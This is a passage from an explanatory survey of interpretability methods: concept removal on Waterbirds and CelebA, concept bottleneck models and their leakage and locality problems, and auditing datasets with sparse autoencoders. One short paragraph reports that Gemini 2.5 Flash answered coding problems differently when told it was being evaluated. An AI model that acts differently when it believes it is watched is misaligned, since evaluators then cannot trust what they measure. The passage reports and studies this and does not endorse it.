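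They then removed these concepts from the activations of test pictures and rescaled each activation to its original length. The table shows accuracy with and without the removal, and for a control that removed the same number of concepts at random. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of class and bias, such as waterbirds on land. In CelebA, the task was to recognise blond hair, which was strongly correlated with gender in training.

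| | Waterbirds: overall | Waterbirds: worst group | CelebA: overall | CelebA: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 82.1% | 45.9% | 95.3% | 43.4% |
| Spurious concepts removed | 86.4% | 63.8% | 94.9% | 53.8% |
| Random concepts removed | 84.8% | 43.7% | 94.1% | 45.4% |

The Waterbirds result is convincing. Removing the concepts improved performance on the worst group by 17.9 points, while removing random ones did not improve it. A separate image-labeling program described the concepts with words like "bamboo" for landbirds and "wave" and "sea" for waterbirds.

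The CelebA result is harder to interpret. The concepts the method found were only weakly correlated with gender, and seemed to represent the length and shape of hair. Vitry and colleagues suggest that a method based on small pieces of a picture can find local signs of gender but can't capture it as a whole. The test set contains only 180 blond men. If they are the worst group, which seems likely, the gain of 10.4 points amounts to about 19 pictures. The results with random removal also varied widely between runs.

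The threshold of 0.55 also needs care, because the researchers chose it on datasets where they already knew the bias. In networks trained on coloured digits without any bias, no concept scored above 0.7, so false alarms between 0.55 and 0.7 are possible. The method also has little evidence to use when a network makes few mistakes on the available pictures. An auditor of such a network would first have to collect pictures that break the likely correlations, such as pictures of turtles at sea.

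## Building models that predict through named concepts

The tests in the previous section estimate whether a finished network uses a concept. Developers can also build a network that has to use concepts. A concept bottleneck model, for example, predicts its answer from named concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this design, which had become less popular once ordinary neural networks grew more accurate at recognising faces and animals.

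### From picture to concepts to answer

The model has two parts. A concept predictor g, usually a large network, turns a picture x into concept scores ĉ = g(x). A final layer f turns those scores into an answer, and it can be as simple as a weighted sum. For example, a model that distinguishes leatherback turtles from loggerheads might compute

score = 3 × "ridged shell" + 1 × "dark skin" − 4 × "hard plates"

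and answer "leatherback" if the score is positive. Suppose it gets a photograph of a leatherback in rippling light:

| Concept | Weight | Predicted value | Contribution | Contribution after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridged shell | 3 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Dark skin | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Hard plates | −4 | 0.9 | −3.6 | 0 |
| Total | | | −0.1 | 3.5 |

The total is just below zero, so the model answers "loggerhead". A biologist who reads the list can see that the shell has no hard plates. She sets the value for hard plates to 0, the program recalculates the total, and the answer changes to "leatherback". With the usual formula for turning a score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), the probability of a leatherback rises from 0.48 to 0.97.

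Such a correction is an intervention, and it also explains the mistake, because the model would have answered correctly if it hadn't falsely detected plates. But the intervention only changes a number inside the model. As Koh and colleagues point out, swelling can help a model predict the severity of arthritis even if swelling doesn't cause arthritis.

Training needs pictures with labels for both the concepts and the answer. If L_C measures the error in the concepts and L_Y the error in the answer, there are three ways to train the model:

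- *Independent* training fits g to minimise L_C and fits f to the true concept labels.
- *Sequential* training fits g first, then fits f to g's predictions, so f can adapt to g's usual mistakes.
- *Joint* training fits both at once to minimise L_Y + λL_C. A very large λ gives roughly the sequential model, and a λ near zero gives an ordinary network that ignores the concept labels.

Koh and colleagues compared these on two tasks. The first was to grade severity from 0 to 3 on knee x-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs. The second was to identify which of 200 species appeared in the Caltech-UCSD bird photographs, using 112 of the dataset's attributes as concepts.

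| Training | Knee grade, typical error | Bird species, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

One experiment simulated a radiologist's corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the true labels. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error in the knee grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model was the most accurate once all ten were correct, probably because its final layer had learned from true values. But true values made the answers of a joint model with λ = 0.01 slightly worse, because its concept scores had drifted away from what their names meant.

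### Variants and the problems they address

The original design needs someone to label every concept in the training pictures. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes how later versions avoid this. Post-hoc bottlenecks keep an existing network and compute concept scores with concept activation vectors, so they need only some examples of each concept. Label-free bottlenecks use a language model's list of concepts and CLIP, as described earlier.

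These lists can contain things that a picture can't show, such as "warm to the touch" in one list for skin lesions. Corrections are also less reliable, according to *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), because a concept that CLIP has matched may not mean what an expert means by the same words.

De Santis and colleagues get their concepts by training a sparse autoencoder on the network's activations. GPT-4.1 names the latents and labels about 1,000 images for each, which costs about 16 cents per concept. They train the bottleneck on these labels rather than the latents because a name is only a hypothesis about what a latent responds to.

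Another problem is accuracy when the list is incomplete. Concept embedding models represent each concept by two lists of numbers, c⁺ for when it is present and c⁻ for when it is absent, and mix them according to the predicted probability p:

ĉ = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻

If p = 0.25, c⁺ = (2, 0) and c⁻ = (0, 4), the final layer receives (0.5, 3). A user who sets p to 1 changes this to (2, 0). The network computes both lists for each picture, so they can also carry information about things that have no name in the bottleneck. In *Learning to Receive Help*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023) trained bird models on only a quarter of the concept groups. Concept embeddings reached 75.5% accuracy, compared with 68.4% for the better of two joint models and 44.8% for an independent one.

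The same paper deals with models that make poor use of corrections. During training, its method simulates a series of corrections and multiplies the penalty for a wrong answer by 1.1 with each one. The model also learns which concept to ask about next. On birds, its accuracy before any corrections was about a point lower than that of ordinary concept embeddings, but it gained roughly 10% when users corrected a random quarter of the concepts. Wrong or malicious corrections also affect it more strongly.

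### How accurate current models are

Yan, Feng and colleagues compared their model, EA-CBM, with twelve other bottleneck models in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026). All of the models used the same version of CLIP. The table shows some of the results. The linear probe predicts the answer directly from CLIP's activations, without concepts. ProtoCBM compares parts of a picture with learned examples. EA-CBM also learns from marks showing where concepts appear in the training pictures, if the dataset includes such marks. FunnyBirds contains artificial birds that differ in their parts.

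| Model | Birds | Everyday objects | Food | FunnyBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 84.4% | 85.5% | 93.1% | 78.8% |
| Label-free | 76.1% | 81.7% | 91.7% | 19.8% |
| Joint | 57.1% | 79.0% | 93.0% | 81.3% |
| Concept embeddings | 79.6% | 81.6% | 91.2% | 84.5% |
| ProtoCBM | 85.6% | 88.0% | 92.7% | 94.9% |
| EA-CBM | 86.0% | 88.4% | 92.5% | 94.7% |

The best bottleneck models therefore match or beat the probe. However, EA-CBM also retrains the last block of CLIP, which stays frozen for the probe. When Yan and colleagues froze that block in EA-CBM too, its accuracy on birds fell to 75.5%, but it still beat the probe on everyday objects and FunnyBirds.

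Models lose more accuracy when their explanations are kept short. De Santis and colleagues restricted models so that about five concepts made up 95% of the contributions to a score. With this restriction, their model classified 72.2% of ImageNet images correctly and a label-free model 62.2%, compared with 76.2% for the original network. Other recent figures are hard to compare because the underlying networks differ. *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports 89.1% accuracy on birds, and *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan et al., 2026) reports 76.9% for a classifier that uses only a written caption of each picture.

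### When a concept score carries more than its concept

Some of these bird results are better than the concepts can easily explain. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to name the species from people's annotations of the same 112 concepts in each picture. The best was right 37.5% of the time, while reported accuracies for widely used bottleneck models exceed 70%. The annotations are noisy, and a score can express degrees that a yes-or-no label can't, so 37.5% isn't a strict limit. But part of the gap comes from *leakage*, information about the answer that the concept scores carry but the concepts themselves don't contain.

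Suppose a knee needs treatment if it has a bone spur, a narrowed joint or both, and each occurs independently in half of all knees. Joint training might produce these scores:

| Bone spur | Narrowed joint | Needs treatment | Score for "bone spur" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.1 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.4 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.9 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.9 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the score identifies every bone spur correctly. With a cut-off of 0.25, it gives the right treatment decision every time, although someone who knew only whether there was a spur could be right at most 75% of the time. The true concept carries 0.31 bits of information about treatment and the score carries 0.81 bits, so the score leaks 0.5 bits.

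Suppose a radiologist sees the score of 0.4, notices that there is no spur and corrects the score to 0. The correction is accurate, but a final layer that relies on this score would switch from the right answer to a wrong one. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, trained models on a task with the same "or" rule. When they gave the concept labels very little weight, the scores for one concept matched the answer more closely than they matched the concept itself.

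Independent training on yes-or-no values prevents this kind of leakage, because the final layer never learns to use intermediate values such as 0.4. But it doesn't solve a problem with the bird labels. Koh and colleagues used majority vote to give all birds of a species the same labels, even for parts that a particular photograph doesn't show. Saralajew and colleagues found that these labels match the annotations of individual pictures only about 82% of the time. A model could match every label by recognising the species and looking up its list.

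Several tests can detect leakage:

- *Compare the information in scores and labels.* The concept-task leakage score measures how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than its true value does. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports 0.052 for a standard bottleneck and 0.098 for concept embeddings. A third model scored only 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the picture and not from its concepts, so a low score doesn't prove that the concepts matter.
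- *Make the concepts meaningless.* *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concept labels between pictures and retrains. Any accuracy well above chance must then come from something else. De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts with random words, and one bottleneck model still matched the ordinary network on birds using one or two "concepts" per prediction. It had labelled each concept only on pictures of certain classes, so learning the concept was nearly the same as learning the class.
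- *Rebuild the answer from the displayed scores.* Saralajew and colleagues tested a concept embedding model trained on the annotations of individual pictures. It was right 67.5% of the time, but a classifier that saw only its concept scores reached 52.2%, and one that saw them rounded to yes or no reached 38.8%.

In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues that concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage has to be inaccurate. With 22 bird concepts, a model without leakage reached 47.6% accuracy. Adding 500 unnamed numbers to the bottleneck raised this to 73.3%. Users could still correct the concepts, because training also penalised wrong answers the model gave when all the concepts were set to their true values. For a typical species, the two models shared 4.3 of their five largest weights, about as many as two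 training runs of the model without leakage shared.

This is a good argument for someone who wants accurate answers and working corrections, but it is less reassuring for an auditor. Together, 500 small unnamed contributions can outweigh five large named ones, and the unnamed ones could include a spurious correlation.

### Whether a score comes from the right part of the picture

A score for "white tail" should depend on the bird's tail. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested this property, which they call locality, with three metrics. Each measures how far a concept's score moves on a scale from 0 to 1, not how often the prediction changes:

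- *Locality leakage* leaves the concept's own region alone and searches for the change elsewhere that moves the score most.
- *Locality intervention* looks through real pictures that have the same true value for the concept and finds the one whose score differs most.
- *Locality masking* blacks out either the concept's own region or that of an unrelated concept. The first should have a large effect and the second almost none.

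For birds, blacking out the body part that a concept describes changed the standard model's score for that concept by 0.113 on average, while blacking out an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. Hiding the tail, for instance, barely affected the prediction of its colour. The difference was even smaller for a label-free model (0.053 and 0.052) and for concept embeddings (0.035 and 0.034). The standard model did somewhat better on photographs of everyday scenes, where the average changes were 0.144 and 0.095.

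Searching for the worst possible change produced larger effects. On artificial pictures of triangles and squares, models with perfect accuracy had average locality leakage of at least 0.4, and a seven-layer model reached 1.0. Yet the same model did well when shapes were blacked out, with scores of 0.50 for the right shape and 0.05 for others. The search seems to show that someone could deliberately fool the model, not that it normally relies on the wrong part of the image.

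Raman and colleagues explain the bird results mainly by concepts that occur together in the training data. If birds with white bellies nearly always have white tails, a network can predict the tail from the belly. They prove a limit on how often such a predictor would be wrong. Suppose there are s clues from other concepts, each applies to at least a share β of pictures, and each is wrong about the tail at most a share α of the time when it applies. The error is then at most

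α + (1 − β)^s

where the second term is the chance that no clue applies, if the clues are independent. With four clues, β = 0.5 and α = 0.05, the limit is 0.05 + 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.11. A network that never looked at a tail could therefore be right about tails at least 89% of the time.

More varied training data should make such clues less reliable, and the locality intervention metric did fall when the training set included more combinations of concepts. But co-occurrence can't be the whole explanation, because locality leakage was still high on the artificial pictures, where positions were independent. Deeper networks did worse on these pictures, even when they had no more parameters than shallow ones.

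Later work has confirmed much of the bird result. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, also find that label-free models often use unrelated regions, and they tie each concept to a typical local feature to prevent this. When Saralajew and colleagues limited each concept score to a patch 33 pixels wide, the accuracy of predicting species from the scores fell from 72% to 43%. Even then, the scores often came from the wrong patch. When all birds of a species shared the same labels, the strongest patch was near the right part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts, because the head is the best clue to the species and the model used it to predict other concepts too. With labels for individual pictures, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

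Yan and colleagues show that training can fix much of this. EA-CBM learns to respond inside a concept's marked region, and to lower the concept's score more when that region is disturbed than when another one is. On birds, its strongest evidence fell in or near the right region 98% of the time, compared with 18% when they trained it without the region marks. Its accuracy was about 86% in both cases, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. With marks and concept labels on just 5% of the training pictures, EA-CBM still located concepts better than all twelve other models, although the test accepts near misses.

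A bottleneck can therefore reflect correlations in its training data while appearing to show reasoning. If most leatherbacks in the training pictures lie on beaches, the value of 0.9 for "ridged shell" may come partly from sand. The concept predictor can still use a spurious cue like this when "beach" isn't on the concept list, but the explanation won't mention it.

The design offers some protection against relying on the background. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network was wrong 63% of the time and the bottleneck models 48–50%, probably because a concept like "black wing" belongs to many species and so appeared on many backgrounds. Even so, the bottleneck models' error was at least twice its usual level. An auditor should edit the background, as in the previous section, and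 check whether the concept scores change as well as the answer.

### Building concepts in or explaining a finished model

A bottleneck model's main advantage over a finished model is that people can inspect how it gets from concepts to an answer. If its final layer is linear, each concept's contribution is exact, whereas TCAV estimates it. A bottleneck model also predicts concepts more accurately than a linear classifier applied to an ordinary network's activations. On knee x-rays, the typical concept error was 0.53 for the bottleneck model and 0.68 for the classifier. For birds, the bottleneck model got 3% of concept labels wrong and the classifier got 9% wrong, although recognising the species may explain some of the difference. On the knee x-rays, the bottleneck model also needed about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network.

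Knee x-rays suit the design especially well because radiologists already grade them using a short list of concepts. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) compares ten concept-based designs on six properties, including resistance to leakage and useful corrections, and none has all six.

The case is much weaker for a general-purpose language model. People use it for tasks as varied as writing poems, proofs and letters, and nobody can list in advance all the concepts these tasks need. If the list is incomplete, the model must either lose accuracy or leak. Cost is probably not the main obstacle. Naming and labelling 131,000 concepts, the number in the largest dictionary that Paulo and Belrose compared, would cost about $21,000 at De Santis and colleagues' prices.

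A long list of concepts has the same problem as the completeness score, which can be high even for meaningless directions if there are enough of them. De Santis and colleagues cite evidence that a large enough bottleneck can match the original network without any training. Using only a few concepts per prediction reduces this problem but also tends to reduce accuracy.

Steerling, the language model from the first section that has concepts built in, shows that the approach is possible for text. But nearly all the evidence on leakage and locality comes from image classifiers, so we don't know how serious these problems would be in a language model. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that researchers working on sparse autoencoders already accept that a model contains more than its named concepts, and try to confine each concept to a known place where people can change it.

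For now, a bottleneck makes more sense for a small classifier that runs alongside a language model, such as one that detects whether a reply refuses a request. People can list the concepts relevant to that task, label examples and correct mistakes.

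## Describing what a dataset contains

A bottleneck model can learn correlations from its training data that its list of concepts doesn't include. An auditor can look for such correlations in the data itself, even before anyone trains a model on it. This used to require paying people to label every item. A program can now use a sparse autoencoder to count thousands of concepts in pictures or text in one pass.

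### Reading every item with the same model

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a *reader model*, a finished network with a sparse autoencoder trained on one of its layers. It doesn't have to be the model that produced the data or the one that will learn from it.
2. Run every item through the reader and record how active each latent is at each patch of a picture or each token of a text.
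3. Combine these values into one number per latent for the whole item. Choi and Lim average over the patches of a picture, so a beach that fills the frame counts for more than a strip of sand. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, take the highest value in a text, so a single mention is enough.
4. Where a yes-or-no answer is more useful, apply a cut-off.
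5. Count the active latents by class, by dataset or in pairs.

Researchers can also compare counts over time. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Gemma 3 and about 262,000 latents to look for behaviours that become more or less common in the records of AI agents as they train.

The counts reflect how the reader model represents the data, which may differ from how a model trained on that data represents it. CLIP has separate latents for airliners and military aircraft, while a small classifier trained on the same pictures might not distinguish them. The classifier might also respond to a faint noise pattern that CLIP does not respond to.

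Readers make mistakes too, which matter most for rare concepts. Suppose a latent is active in 80% of the items that have a concept and in 5% of those that don't. If 1% of a dataset has the concept, the latent is active in 0.8% + 4.95% = 5.75% of items, mostly false alarms. In a second dataset, where 3% of items have it, the figure is 2.4% + 4.85% = 7.25%. The measured gap of 1.5 points is smaller than the true gap of 2 but has the right sign. Comparisons can therefore be more reliable than single counts, as long as the error rates are similar in both datasets. Someone who needs the true share can label some items by hand to estimate the error rates, then calculate

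true share = (measured share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

For the first dataset, this gives (0.0575 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.01.

### Sorting the concepts in an image class

The turtle figures in the first section came from ConceptScope, Choi and Lim's method for datasets of labelled images. It encodes each image with CLIP, then with an autoencoder that has 32,768 latents and was trained on ImageNet. They dropped latents that were never strongly active, because these rarely showed a clear concept. They also dropped latents that were active in too many images to be informative, which left 3,103. GPT-4o named each of these from the five images that activated it most, for about $7 in total. The names only help people read the results, and the sorting that follows doesn't use them.

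For each class, the method sorts concepts into three types. A *target* concept, such as a turtle's shell, is essential for recognising the class. A *context* concept appears with the class but isn't needed to recognise it. A *bias* concept is a context concept that is unusually strong in that class.

To separate targets from context, the method takes 128 images of the class and its 20 strongest latents. For each latent, CLIP compares the class name with the whole image, with the image after the concept's region has gone, and with that region alone. If P is the similarity between name and image, then

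- necessity = average of P(whole image) / P(concept removed)
- sufficiency = average of P(concept alone) / P(whole image)
- alignment = (necessity + sufficiency) / 2

In one image of a freight car, the similarity to "freight car" was 0.25. It fell to 0.20 when the program masked the "freight train" region and rose to 0.27 when it kept only that region. The region's necessity is 0.25 / 0.20 = 1.25, its sufficiency is 0.27 / 0.25 = 1.08, and its alignment, the average of the two, is about 1.17. Masking the railway tracks made almost no difference, and the tracks alone scored lower than the whole image. If they alone scored 0.19, their alignment would be (1.00 + 0.76) / 2 = 0.88.

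A concept counts as a target if its alignment is at least the class's mean plus α standard deviations. Choi and Lim chose α by how cleanly it split the scores into two groups. For ImageNet, α = 1 was only slightly better than α = 0 (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale where 1 is a perfect split), so whether a borderline concept counts as a target is partly a matter of choice.

A concept's strength is its average activity over all images of the class. A context concept is a bias if its strength is at least one standard deviation above the mean strength of the class's context concepts. Suppose the leatherback's context concepts have strengths of 0.30 for "beach", 0.06 for "underwater", 0.02 for "grass", and 0.01 each for "people" and "rope". The mean is 0.08 and the standard deviation is 0.11, so the cut-off is 0.19 and only "beach" is a bias.

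This rule compares concepts only within a class, so "beach" could pass it even if beaches were equally common in every class. Dropping latents that are active nearly everywhere removes only the most extreme cases. The cut-off is also relative, so a class with quite varied backgrounds will usually have some concept above it. ImageNet and the other datasets Choi and Lim searched have an average of 2.45 bias concepts per class. An auditor should treat these as a shortlist and check how common each concept is in the other classes.

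### How well the counts match human labels

Choi and Lim tested the latents on six human-labelled datasets. For each concept, they used labelled training images to find the best-matching latent and set a cut-off, then scored the latent on new images. For comparison, they also scored two captioning models, BLIP-2 and LLaVA-NeXT, by asking a language model whether each caption implied the concept. The scores are F1, which combines the share of the concept's images that a method finds with the share of its detections that are correct. For example, a latent that is active in 80 of 100 beach pictures and in 20 pictures without a beach has an F1 of 0.80.

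| Concepts | Latents | LLaVA-NeXT | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Textures | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Backgrounds | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Facial attributes | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Emotions | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Actions | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

Captions often missed a concept because they were too general, such as "pattern" for a dotted pattern. Both captioning models are old, so newer ones would probably do better. The latents also had an advantage because they were selected using labelled examples. An auditor usually has no such labels and has to find the right latent by its name.

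CLIP may have its own biases that affect the sorting. Choi and Lim pasted 100 albatrosses onto ocean and forest backgrounds and found that CLIP matched the word "albatross" better with the ocean pictures (0.281) than with the forest pictures (0.252). But "ocean" had an alignment score of only 0.83–0.88, compared with 1.05–1.15 for "seabird", so the method correctly treated the ocean as context. Three versions of CLIP trained on different data also agreed closely about which concepts were targets, which is reassuring, although they could all share the same bias.

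In a test with known biases, each class was linked in training to a different attribute, such as a background. The method had to retrieve ten test images showing the attribute linked to another class. It retrieved all ten correctly for Waterbirds and CelebA. For NICO++, a harder dataset of objects in varied settings, 73–74% of the retrieved images were correct, compared with 60–67% for the best of three methods that train a classifier and study its mistakes.

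It also found links that nobody had annotated. Mannequins often appeared with necklaces, and bridegrooms with East Asian settings. In SUN397, a dataset of scene images, ice rinks were associated with New York City. These links are unsurprising in hindsight, but few people would think to test for them.

### Asking a language model what differs

Another approach is to show a language model some items from two datasets and ask how they differ. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) set out this task for text. The aim is to find a statement, such as "is military-related", that is true of one dataset's texts more often than the other's. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) added the user's purpose, so the answer has to be relevant as well as true. For example, someone comparing reports from patients on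 two drugs may want to know about side effects and not about spelling. Language models given the purpose were correct 12% more often on artificial problems and proposed relevant differences 31% more often on open-ended ones.

VisDiff, the method in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023), does the same for pictures. It captions 20 images from each set and asks a language model to propose differences between the captions. CLIP then scores each proposal by how well it separates the two sets, and the program repeats the process with new samples. *RadDiff* (2026) applies the same two stages to radiology images. The second stage scores the proposals on the full datasets because proposals from so few images may not be representative.

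Scoring only filters proposals, so it can't recover one that the language model never made. If 5% of the images in one set show motorcycles, a random sample of 20 contains no motorcycle images 36% of the time and just one 38% of the time. If only 1% show them, the sample has none 82% of the time. Drawing more samples helps, but the language model is still unlikely to mention motorcycles when only one image in a sample shows them.

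### Comparing a million images

*LatentDiff* reads every image instead of sampling. It records how active each latent is across the two sets and measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ KL(A‖M) + ½ KL(B‖M)

Here A and B are the distributions of the latent's activity in the two sets, M is the average of A and B, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the section on reliance. The difference in average activity shows which set has more of the concept.

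Suppose a simplified latent, which is either on or off, is on in 10% of set A and 2% of set B. The divergence is 0.022 bits. If the latent is on in 50% of A and 42% of B, the gap is still eight points, but the divergence is only 0.005 bits. Divergence therefore gives more weight to differences in rare concepts than subtraction does.

A second search, which doesn't depend on the dictionary, trains a small classifier on CLIP's activations to tell the two sets apart. If the sets are the same size and the classifier gives an image a 95% chance of coming from A, images like it are about 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 times as common in A as in B. A captioning model and a language model then describe the ten images that the classifier ranks as most typical of each set, so only 20 images need captions.

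To test the method, the researchers built pairs of datasets that differed in few images. For example, both sets contain dogs in many settings, but only one includes dogs with surfboards and only the other includes dogs with motorcycles. The score measures how close in meaning a method's best guess is to the missing object's name, with a maximum of 1. VisDiff scored 0.30, and five latents scored 0.55. Three latents combined with two descriptions from the second search scored 0.68, better than five latents or five descriptions alone. VisDiff took 5.4 hours, and the latents took 0.96 hours. VisDiff tended to do worse as the missing object became rarer, but the latents did not.

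On VisDiff's own benchmark, where nearly every image differs between the sets, the latents were clearly better on easy pairs (0.82 compared with 0.70) but about equal on medium and hard ones. Their advantage is mostly in finding rare differences in large sets.

The largest test split ImageNet's training images into two sets of about 650,000 and removed a different category of at least 6,500 images from each. Processing all the images with CLIP took about ten hours on one GPU, and a comparison then took a few minutes. The average score was 0.41. Successes included "builder" for buildings and "armor" for protective coverings, so a guess could count as a success even if it matched only loosely. In the smaller tests, the exact name of the missing object was among the top five guesses only 24% of the time. Some misses were reasonable, such as "pasture" when the missing object was a horse. Even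 so, a person should look at the images behind each guess before accepting it.

### Comparing collections of text

Jiang and colleagues run text through Llama 3.3 70B and a 65,536-latent autoencoder that the company Goodfire trained on chatbot conversations. To compare two datasets, they find the share of documents in each where a latent is active, then subtract one share from the other. If a latent for "asks a clarifying question" is active in 300 of 1,000 replies from one chatbot and 100 of 1,000 from another, the difference is 20 percentage points. With several datasets, they take the share in one dataset and subtract the highest share among the others, so a large difference means the property is distinctive of that dataset.

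They first tried this on differences they already knew. One test compared descriptions of films in one genre with descriptions of other films, and another compared chatbot replies in different tones with ordinary ones. GPT-5 judged whether the five latents that differed most between the two datasets matched the true difference, giving 1 for a match, 0.5 for a related answer and 0 for an unrelated one. The averages were 0.75 for films and 0.80 for tones. When GPT-5 read the datasets and described the main difference itself, it scored 0.90 for films and 0.78 for tones. On datasets of this size, asking a strong language model works about as well or better.

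The scoring may slightly underrate the latents. One answer for the "organized" tone was a latent for transitions between questions and answers, and it received only 0.5. But the chatbot's instruction for that tone was to answer as a list of frequently asked questions, so the latent was arguably more accurate than the official label.

When a comparison has no known answer, a language model renames the 200 latents with the largest differences and condenses them into at most ten hypotheses. A language model then judges every reply to check each hypothesis. The alternative methods have a language model compare replies to the same prompt and then either summarise or cluster the differences. The table shows how many tokens each method processed to produce its hypotheses.

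| Comparison | Latents | Language model, summarised | Language model, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three chatbots, each against nine others | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| A fine-tuned model and its original | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| Replies with and without a system prompt | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

Using latents took about a half to an eighth as many tokens as the other methods. The reduction is largest when comparing many chatbots, because the reader model processes each reply only once, while the other methods process the replies again for every comparison. When the hypotheses were checked, those from latents also showed larger differences on average.

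The chatbots were all from 2025 or earlier. Grok-4 offered further help 46 points more often than GPT-5, the next highest, and also asked for missing context 46 points more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 51 points more likely than any other to open with a phrase like "Of course!". The clustering method also found Grok-4's offers of help, with nearly the same figure, so such habits can be discovered without latents.

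When the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was being evaluated, its answers to coding problems became more structured, with more step-by-step analysis. Telling it that it was deployed in production had much the same effect, so the change may come from having any such message rather than from the mention of evaluation.

### Concepts that occur together

Counting pairs of concepts can reveal links that nobody suspected, without any class labels. The difficulty is choosing a measure. Two common concepts will often appear together by chance, while a rare pair may be closely linked and appear in only a few texts. Jiang and colleagues use normalised pointwise mutual information:

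NPMI(A, B) = ln[P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))] / −ln P(A and B)

The fraction inside the brackets is how often the concepts occur together divided by how often they would if they were unrelated. Dividing by −ln P(A and B) puts the result on a scale from −1 to 1, where −1 means the concepts never occur together, 0 means they are unrelated, and 1 means they always occur together.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 texts have concept A, 25 have concept B, and 15 have both. If the concepts were unrelated, an average of 1,000 × 0.020 × 0.025 = 0.5 texts would have both, so the pair is 30 times as common as expected. The result is ln 30 / −ln 0.015 = 3.40 / 4.20 ≈ 0.81.

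Many high-scoring pairs are trivial, such as "dog" and "pet", so Jiang and colleagues keep only pairs of latents whose names have dissimilar meanings. They tested the method by adding ten unusual texts to 990 from the Pile, a large and varied text collection. In separate tests, the added texts were Croatian with many emojis, discussions of baseball rules in slang, or conservative economic opinions in academic prose. Pairs of latents revealed the planted link each time. When a language model was given the same 1,000 texts, whether it found the links depended on the order of the texts.

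The language model read a larger corpus of 10,000 texts, 1% of them planted, in ten batches of 1,000. It detected the baseball slang in all ten batches but the Croatian emojis in only one, so running it many times and combining the answers would find more of the planted patterns, though it would also cost more.

In a set of internet comments, offensive language tended to occur with mentions of race, gender and religion. In the Pile, latents for questions and answers co-occurred with latents for software because the collection includes many pages from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

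The 65,536 latents form about 2.1 billion pairs, so some pairs will score highly by chance. Suppose that 10,000 latents are each active in exactly three of 1,000 texts, with no real links between them. The probability that two such latents share at least two texts is about 0.000018, but they form about 50 million pairs, so about 900 pairs would share two or more texts. Each of these pairs would have an NPMI of at least 0.87, higher than that of the real link in the example above.

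An auditor can avoid most of these chance links by requiring a minimum number of shared texts, perhaps ten, and by searching one half of the data and checking the results in the other. Jiang and colleagues used a different check, in which they renamed each latent in a pair separately, had a language model judge which texts contained each concept, and recalculated the NPMI. Pairs suggested by the latents generally scored higher than those suggested by a language model or a standard topic model. This check catches wrong names, but it can still confirm a chance link if the judge reads the same texts in which the search found the pair.

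### A phrase that Tulu 3 learned

The same measure can link concepts in prompts with concepts in replies. Jiang and colleagues applied it to 10,000 examples from the data used to fine-tune Tulu 3, a language model based on Llama 3.1 8B. Latents for mathematics, lists and LaTeX (a system for typesetting formulas) in the prompts were correlated with a latent for "hope" in the replies. The researchers read the examples and found maths answers containing the sentence "I hope it is correct".

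They then compared maths prompts whose replies had the sentence with those whose replies lacked it, and identified five features that might trigger it. They wrote new prompts that varied these features to test whether Tulu 3 had learned to link them with the sentence. The model produced the sentence, especially for problems with several parts and a character, such as a story about someone counting apples. Such features sometimes triggered it even in coding problems. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, another model built on the same base, never produced it.

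The sentence came from a formatting instruction to the model that generated the training examples. It is harmless, but the same process could pass on a worse habit. A language model asked to find correlations in the same data missed this one. The case is also more complete than most because the researchers tested the trained model after finding the correlation. Removing the sentence from the data and retraining would be an even stronger test.

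### Concepts the reader lacks and names that mislead

A dataset can look free of a concept because the model reading it has no latent for that concept. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the planted-text test using Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 latents, they recovered none of the links, and no latent had "Croatian" or "Slavic" in its name. Using the same model with 65,000 latents, they recovered some links, with more noise.

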